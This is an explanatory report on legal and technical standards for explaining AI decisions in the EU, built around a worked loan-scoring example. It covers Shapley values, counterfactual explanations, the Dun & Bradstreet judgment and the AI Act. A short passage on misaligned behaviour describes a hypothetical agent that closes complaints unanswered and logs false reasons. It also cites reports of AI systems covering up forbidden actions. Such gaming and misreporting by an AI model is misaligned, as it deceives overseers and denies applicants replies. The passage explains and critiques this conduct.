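# What Counts as an Adequate Explanation of an AI Decision in the EU, China and the United States

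## What an explanation of an AI decision is

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, for a person's use, of why an AI system produced an output or of how the system works in general. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents referred to transparency or explainability. The European Union, China and the United States all have rules or official policies that require explanations for at least some AI systems. But "explanation" means different things in these rules and policies, so an explanation that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

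Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications and refuses an applicant who scores below the pass mark. If the applicant asks why, the bank could truthfully answer in several ways. It could name the facts that lowered the score most, or say how much more income would have been enough. It could also hand over the scoring formula, or a file on the data and tests behind it. The applicant, the bank's auditor and a court would probably not all want the same answer.

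### What a rule has to settle

Anyone who drafts a duty to explain has to decide who receives the explanation, what it covers, what form it takes, when it is due, and who checks that it is true.

Most other features of an explanation depend on who receives it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a developer may want help with debugging, while a regulator wants to know whether the system meets a legal requirement. An explanation may cover one decision, the whole model, or the way people built it. The NIST report draws a similar line between a system's output (for a loan, approval or denial) and its process, meaning the design, data and workflow behind the output. An explanation can range in form from a one-line alert to a long technical report.

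What an explanation can contain depends on when it is given. A 2019 Illinois law, which O'Shaughnessy describes, requires companies that assess video interviews with AI to explain beforehand how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses. The company cannot give reasons for its decision at that point because it has not made one. Under US credit law, the lender must give its reasons after refusing credit, and they must concern that specific refusal.

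The truth of an explanation is the easiest of these matters to leave out. Phillips and colleagues count a system as supplying an explanation even if the explanation is wrong or unintelligible. They treat accuracy as a separate requirement, which somebody has to check. O'Shaughnessy warns that where only developers use explanations, the same firm produces the explanation, judges it and decides what to do about it.

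O'Shaughnessy's five case studies, drawn from US and EU policy as of September 2023, illustrate how much policies can differ on what counts as an explanation of an AI decision.

| Instrument | Who receives the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | The refused applicant | The principal reasons for one decision |
| US Federal Reserve guidance SR 11-7 (2011) | The bank's own reviewers and managers | A model's design, assumptions, testing and limits |
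| Colorado insurance law SB21-169 (2021) | The state insurance regulator | How an insurer uses outside consumer data in its algorithms |
| Proposed EU AI Liability Directive (2022) | A person claiming damages in court | Documents and logs necessary to prove a plausible claim |
| Idaho law H118 on pretrial risk scores (2019) | The public | All data, documents and records behind a scoring tool |

Only the credit act entitles a person to reasons for an individual decision. The Idaho law requires developers to open their records but does not require anyone to explain anything, so defence lawyers, researchers and watchdogs must interpret the records themselves. In Colorado, insurers owe their explanation to a regulator whose limited staff oversees hundreds of firms, and O'Shaughnessy doubts that it has the resources to judge technical details. Researchers' explanation techniques are often too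 complex for regulators to evaluate and too uncertain for a pass-or-fail legal test, and they explain only a small part of a system. O'Shaughnessy advises lawmakers to name the audience for an explanation and to specify whether the duty covers the model alone or its data as well.

### Explanation, interpretability, transparency and traceability

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes explainability from interpretability. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. "Your debts were too high" explains an output, whereas interpretability would let someone follow how the model's computations turn a debt figure into a lower score. Anyone who understands a model's workings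 can also explain its output, but people can often say something useful about the outputs of a model whose workings they don't understand.

The two terms are not used consistently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the agency's risk management framework for AI, nearly reverses their meanings, using "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why. Either term is therefore unclear in a regulation that doesn't define it.

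Transparency is broader than explanation. NIST ties it to the question of what happened in the system, and it covers design decisions, training data, the model's structure, and who decided to deploy it. A bank that publishes all this is transparent even if applicants never learn why they were refused. A system is traceable if an auditor can reconstruct from records how people built, tested and used it. The checklist in *Task 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, includes typical examples of such records, such as which data were used to train the model and which to test it, and a log of every update and its effect on the outputs. An auditor could use such a log to establish which version of the model turned an applicant down, but might still not know why it did so.

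### The example applicant

Take a fictitious lender with a very simple model:

Score = 500 + 4 × income − 3 × debt + 0.5 × months at current address

Income and debt are in thousands, and the lender approves any score of 600 or more. The average applicant earns 40, owes 10 and has spent 36 months at the same address, which gives a score of 648. The example applicant earns 30, owes 20 and has spent 6 months at the same address, which gives a score of 563, so the lender refuses the application.

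The formula is itself a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves across all cases. It shows that a thousand of extra income adds four points for every applicant. A local explanation covers one output for one case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly care about global explanations, and individual customers about local ones. The two differ little for a formula this simple. They differ more when a model treats different combinations of inputs differently, because the general pattern may not describe an individual case.

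### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

One kind of local explanation is a feature attribution, a list of inputs with a number for how much each pushed the output up or down. A widespread way of computing the numbers comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out how the idea carries over to predictions. The inputs take the place of the players and the prediction takes the place of the payout. Reveal the applicant's details one at a time, note how far the expected score moves as each arrives, and average those movements over every order in which the details could arrive. For input *j* out of *m* inputs:

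$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq \{1,\dots,m\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *S* is a set of inputs already revealed, and *v(S)* is the score one would expect knowing only those. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. For the example applicant's income there are four cases:

| Already revealed | Expected score before | Expected score after revealing income | Change | Share of orderings |
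|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 648 | 608 | −40 | 1/3 |
| Debt | 618 | 578 | −40 | 1/6 |
| Address | 633 | 593 | −40 | 1/6 |
| Debt and address | 603 | 563 | −40 | 1/3 |

The change is −40 every time, so the average is also −40. Aas and colleagues prove that in any linear model with statistically independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from the average. Income gives 4 × (30 − 40) = −40, debt gives −3 × (20 − 10) = −30, and address gives 0.5 × (6 − 36) = −15. The total is −85, which is the difference between 563 and 648. Shapley values always add up in this way, which is much of their appeal.

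The averaging matters only when inputs interact. Suppose the lender also subtracts 30 points from anyone who both earns less than 35 and owes more than 15, and every unrevealed input is set to its average. Revealing the example applicant's income lowers the score by 40 points if the debt is still unknown and by 70 if it has already been revealed. Income's average contribution is therefore −55. Debt's becomes −45 by the same reasoning, so the two inputs share the penalty equally.

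Somebody also has to choose the starting point. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds the average a reasonable choice for linear models but notes that a common alternative sets every input to zero. Under the original formula, an applicant with no income, no debt and no time at the address scores 500. Measured from that score, the example applicant's income contributes +120. Income had lowered the score more than any other input, and now it raises the score the most, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

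The calculation also assumes that income and debt are independent, which is unlikely. Suppose people who earn 30 owe 14 on average, and people who owe 20 earn 35 on average. Learning the applicant's income then also changes the expected debt, so income's contribution becomes −36 instead of −40, and debt's becomes −34 instead of −30. An applicant who received only the list of contributions could not tell whether the lender had treated income and debt as independent.

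### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued for another kind of answer, a statement of what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change. Their illustration is a person who failed to get a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. The example applicant is 37 points short, and three statements of this sort are true. With everything else the same, the applicant would have passed with

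- an income of 39.25, or
- a debt of about 7.7, or
- 80 months at the address.

Mixtures work as well. An income of 34 with a debt of 13 scores exactly 600.

The lender must choose which counterfactual to send. Wachter and colleagues consider the smallest change ideal, but which change is smallest depends on how it is measured. In money, the applicant needs 9,250 more income or 12,300 less debt, so the income change is smaller. Staying put costs nothing but takes another six years and two months. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open. They think that several counterfactuals, chosen for what the person can actually change, will often be more helpful than the single closest one.

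This kind of explanation is meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Contesting is the least obvious of these purposes. If the applicant owes 7 but the lender's file wrongly shows 20, the applicant can see from the threshold of 7.7 that the mistake decided the case.

Attributions and counterfactuals can differ even in this tiny model, because an attribution compares the applicant with the average, while a counterfactual depends on the pass mark. The applicant's short stay at the address lowers the score by 15 points, but raising it to the average of 36 months would only bring the score to 578, and the lender would still refuse.

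### Deep networks and language models

A deep neural network can't be reduced to a short formula. Its parameters, which can number in the billions, interact non-linearly through many layers, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that nobody can conclusively attribute its output to particular combinations of inputs. Exact Shapley values are also impractical for models with many inputs, because the calculation runs over every subset of the inputs. Three inputs have eight subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten inputs. Beyond that, software such as Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Counterfactuals are easier to obtain, because one can find them by altering the inputs and observing the output, without access to the model's internals. The faithfulness of any such explanation is how well it matches what actually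 produced the output, and researchers have found many unfaithful explanations.

*llmSHAP* (2025) notes that the Shapley value cannot be applied to language models in a straightforward way, and the loan example suggests why. The scoring model takes three numbers and returns one. A language model might read a letter of application and write a paragraph about it. A word in the letter has no obvious "average", and there is no single figure for the words' contributions to add up to. Language models also choose each fragment of text partly by a random draw, so the same letter can produce different paragraphs on different runs.

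One can also ask a language model for its reasons. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system with which a person could discuss a decision back and forth, but chatbots now make that ordinary. A model's stated reasons are therefore another kind of explanation, and one that is easy to obtain. However, the model generates them in the same way as the decision, and they may not describe what produced the decision. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) tests this on financial data by comparing the reasons that language models give for their credit-risk predictions with measured Shapley attributions.

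Researchers can also try to explain a model by studying its internals. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts local explanations, which justify one output, with mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain how the whole model works. Much of the research on internals looks for features (internal patterns that correspond to something a person can recognise) and circuits (connected parts of the network that carry out a step together). This research is necessary because a language model learns its own strategies in training rather than following rules that people wrote. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that a model's developers do not understand how it does most of what it does.

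No one can yet give a complete account of how a large language model works internally, and two of the leading interpretability teams no longer make this their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A rule requiring a complete account would, for now, exclude all large language models.

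### Misaligned behaviour

The lender in the example might make a mistake or treat a group of applicants unfairly, but its formula has no aims of its own. An AI system that carries out tasks can also be misaligned, meaning that its behaviour serves a goal other than the one its developers or users intended. Suppose the lender tells an AI agent to reduce the number of unresolved complaints from refused applicants, intending it to answer them. The agent marks the complaints as resolved without answering any, so the count that the lender measures falls but the applicants get no reply. The agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal, whereas misreading a complaint and sending the wrong reply would be an error in pursuit of the right one. Lindsey mentions actual cases of cyber exploits against real people and systems, and of AI systems trying to cover up actions that their instructions ruled out.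 The lender's agent could likewise attach a reason such as "applicant informed of the decision" to every complaint it closed, and a manager who read only the reasons would find nothing wrong.

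## The GDPR and the refused phone contract: the Dun &amp; Bradstreet judgment

In the EU, a refused applicant's claim to an explanation rests mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data protection law that has applied since May 2018. It places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. For the example applicant, this is the lender. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to have individual decisions explained. The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. The case concerned a refused phone contract at 10 euros a month.

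### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

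| Provision | When it applies | What the controller owes the person |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The controller collects data from the person | Notice of any Article 22 decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the expected consequences |
| Article 14 | The controller gets the data from another source | The same |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks | The same |
| Article 22(3) | The controller relies on a contract or on consent | Human intervention, and a chance to give a view and contest the decision |
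| Recital 71 | The controller makes an Article 22 decision | The Article 22(3) safeguards and an explanation of the decision |

Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that the binding articles require only a general description of the system. Notice under Articles 13 and 14 comes before any decision, so it cannot give reasons for one. Article 15 uses the same words, and they gave it the same meaning. They also pointed out that legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital. On this reading, the lender would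 have to tell the example applicant that it scores income, debt and time at an address, but not why this application failed.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and help them use their other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that general and individual explanations can be separated so neatly, because someone with a full account of a deterministic system and its inputs can work out the individual result. Anyone with the example lender's formula and the applicant's three figures can calculate the score of 563.

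Much of the disagreement was about Article 15. A person can use it after a decision, when the reasons for it exist, but its wording matches that of articles that apply before a decision is made.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

Many lenders buy their credit scores from an agency. When a lender refuses someone, the agency can say that it didn't make the decision, and the lender can say that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. When someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, about the score behind the refusal, SCHUFA said that the lender had made the decision.

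The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the advisory opinion that preceded the phone contract judgment, restates the holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The agency therefore owes the person information about the logic behind the score. Otherwise only the lender would have had this duty, and it usually doesn't have that information.

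### The phone contract

The woman in the Austrian case, whom the court papers call CK, wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her.

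The agency had given CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had already done enough.

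CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court. That court had to specify what the agency must hand over, and it appointed an expert to advise it. According to the expert, CK needed at least

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (as when everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points).

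The expert also asked for a list of other people's scores under the same rule, from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check these answers. According to Richard de la Tour's opinion, the list was to cover at least 25 comparable people and was not to be anonymous.

The Vienna court had good reason to want the information CK received checked, because it showed a very good credit rating, yet the assessment behind the refusal implied that she couldn't afford 10 euros a month. In 2022 the court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" requires, whether the person must be able to verify it, and how far a trade secret can limit it.

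### What the Court required

The Court of Justice began by reasoning that people need this information because they cannot effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. It read Article 15(1)(h) together with recital 71 and concluded that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. This conclusion is much closer to Selbst and Powles's position than to that of their opponents.

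The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the specific result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the controller used. A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from giving an explanation.

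The Court suggested it might be enough, for a credit profile like CK's, to state how much a change in the person's data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. Wachter and Mittelstadt had also argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation.

The expert had thought that CK could understand her profile only with the formula and the values that went into it. The Court evidently disagreed, at least about what a layperson needs. But if the Vienna court found that the "actual" assessment differed from the one disclosed to CK, the agency would have to explain how it had arrived at the actual one.

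### Trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because EU law requires the interests involved to be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

A controller that believes part of the answer contains a trade secret or other people's personal data must now give that part to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but secrecy cannot justify refusing all information.

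This procedure lets someone independent examine the real formula, which CK had failed to achieve in years of litigation. But if only the judge sees the details, the person may still be unable to check the explanation or argue against it, a problem the Vienna court had raised in its questions.

### The example applicant's letter

Suppose the example applicant, who scored 563 against a pass mark of 600, asks the lender for an explanation under Article 15. The judgment suggests how a court might treat four possible replies.

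| The lender's reply | Probably adequate? |
|---|---|
| "Your score was 563 and you needed 600." | No. The applicant learns neither which data the lender used nor why the score was low. |
| "We gave equal weighting to your income, debt and time at your address." | No. It is untrue, and it is as uninformative as the answer CK received. |
| The formula, with no comment | Doubtful. The Court's objection was to complex formulas and this one is simple, but many applicants would still struggle with it. |
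| "We used your income of 30, your debt of 20 and your 6 months at your address. With an income of 39.25 and no other change, you would have passed." | Probably. It identifies the data and states a change that would have altered the result. |

The last reply assumes that the lender calculates its own scores. If an agency supplied the score, it might not know the lender's pass mark. It could tell the applicant that an extra thousand in income adds four points, but not how much income would have been enough. The court did not specify whether "a different result" means a different score or a different decision. Under SCHUFA, the score itself counts as the decision, so an agency could plausibly argue that explaining the score is sufficient.

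Even a true counterfactual can leave out an important rule. In the earlier variation, applicants lose 30 points if they earn less than 35 and owe more than 15, which lowers this applicant's score to 533. The income needed to pass is still 39.25 and the debt figure is still about 7.7, because reaching either one avoids the penalty. The lender could truthfully send both figures without revealing the penalty. Only the third counterfactual would hint at it, because the time needed at the address rises from 80 months to 140.

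A duty to explain the principles "actually applied" should cover the penalty. A lender that only explained how different data would have changed the result, as the Court suggested, could easily leave the penalty out.

### Who can check the explanation

Article 15 separately entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so an applicant can find a wrong debt figure in the lender's file. Checking the reasoning is much harder, because many different formulas could produce a score of 563 from the same three figures.

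The expert's list of 25 other people would have made a real check possible. The example lender's original formula has four fixed numbers: the starting 500 and the three weights. The data and exact scores of four sufficiently different applicants are enough to work out all four numbers, and the other 21 applicants can then be used to test the formula. But the list would also reveal the lender's formula and the finances of 25 strangers to the applicant. The Court did not order the agency to give CK such a list. Where verification depends on protected material, the authority or the court carries it out.

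Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a controller, but they first need a reason to investigate. CK's reason was that a very good rating had apparently led to a refusal. The known fines arose from similar cases. In 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank 300,000 euros after it automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit score, and then described its scoring only in general terms. In September 2025, seven months after the judgment, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros because it had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings and had not adequately explained the refusals when they asked.

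In all three cases the refusal itself looked wrong. An applicant with poor finances who receives a plausible but false explanation would have much less reason to complain. The judgment also gives authorities no method for testing an explanation, such as rerunning the model with altered data. The process can be slow too. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Luxembourg judgment, and the case still had to go back to Vienna after that.

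### When a human takes part

The right covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal. Under the 2018 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, which the Court cites on other points, token review is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, and found the human involvement little more than symbolic.

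SCHUFA further limits this way of avoiding the duty to explain when a lender buys the score from an agency. If the lender's employee almost always follows the score, the lender draws strongly on it, and the agency must still provide an explanation.

If the employee really weighs the score against other evidence, such as bank statements and a conversation with the applicant, Article 22 probably does not apply. The GDPR's duty to explain the logic is certain only for Article 22 decisions, so the applicant has a weaker claim to know what the model contributed, even though the hearing may have been fairer. Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of this gap with a separate right to explanation.

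### What the judgment asks of a language model

In CK's case, the expert expected the score to reduce to a formula. Suppose a lender gives each applicant's letter to a language model, which answers "approve" or "refuse", and nobody reviews the answer. The lender has the same duty to explain the decision, because complexity is no excuse, but it is harder to see what explanation would fulfil that duty.

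Even identifying which data the model used is difficult. The lender can truthfully say that it gave the model the whole letter, but if the letter mentions an illness or a foreign address, the applicant will want to know whether that made a difference, and the lender may not know.

The lender would have to test an explanation generated by the model before relying on it. Such an explanation would be concise and easy to read, but it may not describe what produced the refusal, and the Court's standard is the procedure "actually applied".

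The lender would do better to change the letter and run the model again. Suppose the model refuses in 18 of 20 runs on the original letter, but in only 3 of 20 after the lender changes the stated income from 30 to 40. The lender can then tell the applicant that a higher income would very probably have changed the result. It could test the illness and the address in the same way. This fits the Court's suggestion about variations in the data, but it shows only how the model responds to particular changes. A court could still decide that this does not adequately explain the principles behind the result.

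The judgment contains no exemption for cases where no true and intelligible account is possible. The lender would then have to use a different model or give a human a real part in the decision.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. These changes are not yet law. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that talks cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February.

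The Commission wants Article 22 to state when a controller may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), brings back the language of a right. However, it keeps another of the Commission's changes, under which an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That change would defeat an argument applicants can make now, that a lender with loan officers has no need to refuse people automatically.

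The June draft does not amend Article 15, the basis of the right to explanation, but it would make some requests easier to refuse. A controller could reject a request, or charge for it, if it showed that the person had an abusive intention, for instance because they had offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. The Commission's version covers people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to use the Commission's wording against an applicant who wanted the explanation for a lawsuit over the loan.

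In Parliament, a joint committee draft from June largely keeps an earlier committee text's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the two institutions agree on a final text, the version of Article 22 that the Court interpreted remains in force.

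## The EU AI Act: instructions for deployers and reasons for the people affected

The GDPR's right to an explanation is least certain when a human has a real part in making the decision. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers that situation, but little of the Act deals with giving reasons to the people affected. Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act as a product safety regulation, whereas the GDPR sets out people's rights directly. Most of the Act's explanation duties concern what the maker of an AI system must tell the organisations that use it and the authorities that supervise it.

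The Act calls whoever develops or markets a system its provider, and whoever uses it its deployer. The explanation duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and others because Annex III lists their use, for example in recruitment, exam scoring or credit scoring.

Suppose the example lender bought its scoring software from a company that fitted the weights to past loans. The company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. (If people had chosen the weights by hand, the Act would probably not apply, because its definition of an AI system is not meant to cover rules that people alone have set.)

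| Who receives the information | Provision | Who owes it | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer and its staff | Articles 13 and 14 | The provider | Instructions for use, and a system that staff can interpret and overrule |
| The authorities | Articles 11 and 12, Annex IV | The provider, and the deployer for logs it holds | Technical documentation and logs |
| The person affected | Article 86 | The deployer | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

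Few of these duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and is separate from the proposals to amend the GDPR.

### What the lender and its staff must understand

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, they must include how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

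Interpreting an output is easier than explaining it. If the instructions state that 12 in 100 borrowers with scores between 550 and 575 later missed payments, a loan officer can interpret an applicant's score of 563 without knowing that the applicant's low income lowered it more than any other factor.

The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could read this as allowing it to sell a system that gives no reasons. The lender could reply that its staff can't use a score appropriately if they don't know what lowered it. The provider could also argue that Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The lender may therefore owe applicants an explanation that its supplier never designed the software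 to support.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system, here the loan officers. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret and overrule its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from a German engineering association, notes that Article 14 gives providers design and information duties and gives deployers operational ones. The lender must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

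People who are aware of automation bias don't necessarily resist it. An officer who has taken the training may still accept every recommendation, and a reason such as "income too low" beside the score may make a wrong refusal more convincing.

If the lender instead uses a general-purpose chatbot to score applications, it becomes the provider under Article 25, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk use. It must then write the instructions and documentation itself. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the chatbot's original provider to share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The lender would then have to document a model it did not build and cannot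 inspect.

### What the authorities can examine

The provider must write technical documentation before it sells the scoring software, and keep it for ten years. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms,
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them,
- what the system is designed to optimise for,
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected them,
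- signed and dated test reports, and
- an assessment of what deployers need in order to interpret the output.

Smaller companies may give the same information on a simplified form.

The file mainly describes how people built the system and what they wanted it to do. The provider of a neural network could complete it truthfully without knowing how the network turns an application into a score.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. So a log might show only that version 4.2 of the scoring software gave the example applicant 563 points on 3 March. If the provider has kept that version, an auditor could run it again with a different income and see whether the score changes.

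Deployers must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months, and financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law requires. A rejected job applicant who asks for an explanation after seven months might find that the employer has already deleted the log.

The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance before the system goes on the market. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an assessment by an outside body. The market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor, can later demand the documentation and the training data. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documentation, and under the Omnibus they request it through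 the market surveillance authority.

The Omnibus also lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies to explain the AI systems it supervises and to give it access to them. These include systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include many systems from financial institutions. During an inspection, the office can question staff, and a company that does not answer correctly and completely risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. Applicants have no comparable way to force a lender to correct a false explanation.

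### Who can ask under Article 86

Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, but only if several conditions are met.

The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. A provider can sometimes avoid this classification by concluding that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, such as credit scoring systems. A provider that relies on it must document its assessment and register the system, but the Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the public register. A rejected job applicant may therefore be unable to find out why the provider did not classify its recruitment tool as high-risk.

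Article 86 excludes the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which are safety components of critical infrastructure such as roads, water and electricity. If such a system shut down part of the grid, a household that lost power could not use Article 86 to ask why.

The deployer must have taken the decision "on the basis of" the system's output, which covers a loan officer who considers the score and then refuses the loan. Recital 171 is narrower, covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. If the officer gave equal weight to the score, the bank statements and a conversation with the applicant, the lender could rely on the recital to refuse an explanation. The applicant would have the better argument, since a recital cannot override an article.

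The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, the same test as in Article 22 of the GDPR. A loan refusal should meet this test. The person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so an applicant who suspects discrimination does not have to prove it first.

Even then, EU or national law may restrict the right, for example to protect a police investigation. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. If nobody reviewed the refusal, the applicant already has the GDPR right that the Court of Justice recognised in Dun & Bradstreet. Article 86 might still add an account of the system's role if the answer under the GDPR left that out.

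Two newer directives leave fewer cases for Article 86 to cover. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for an explanation whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, gives people who work through apps a right to an explanation of automated or AI-supported decisions. Article 86 therefore probably matters more to a job applicant whose CV a recruitment tool ranked too low than to a borrower who was refused credit.

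### What the lender would have to tell the applicant

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The right is certain only if the decision is solely automated | The right exists even if a person takes the decision |
| Who owes the explanation | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The deployer that took the decision |
| What it covers | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
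| Time limit for the answer | One month, which the controller can extend by two | None stated |
| Where to complain | The data protection authority | The market surveillance authority |

If a loan officer reviewed the example applicant's case, a reply under Article 86 might be: "Our software scored you at 563 and recommends refusal below 600. A loan officer read your bank statements and agreed, mainly because your income is low for the amount you owe." This reply describes the software's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't include the formula or the income that would have been enough, and Article 86 doesn't mention either.

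Whether the reply is true depends partly on how often officers follow the software. If officers at this lender follow it in 499 of 500 cases, saying that an officer "agreed" makes the review sound more independent than it is. An honest account of the software's role would include that figure, which would also help the applicant argue that the review was a formality and that the decision was solely automated under the GDPR.

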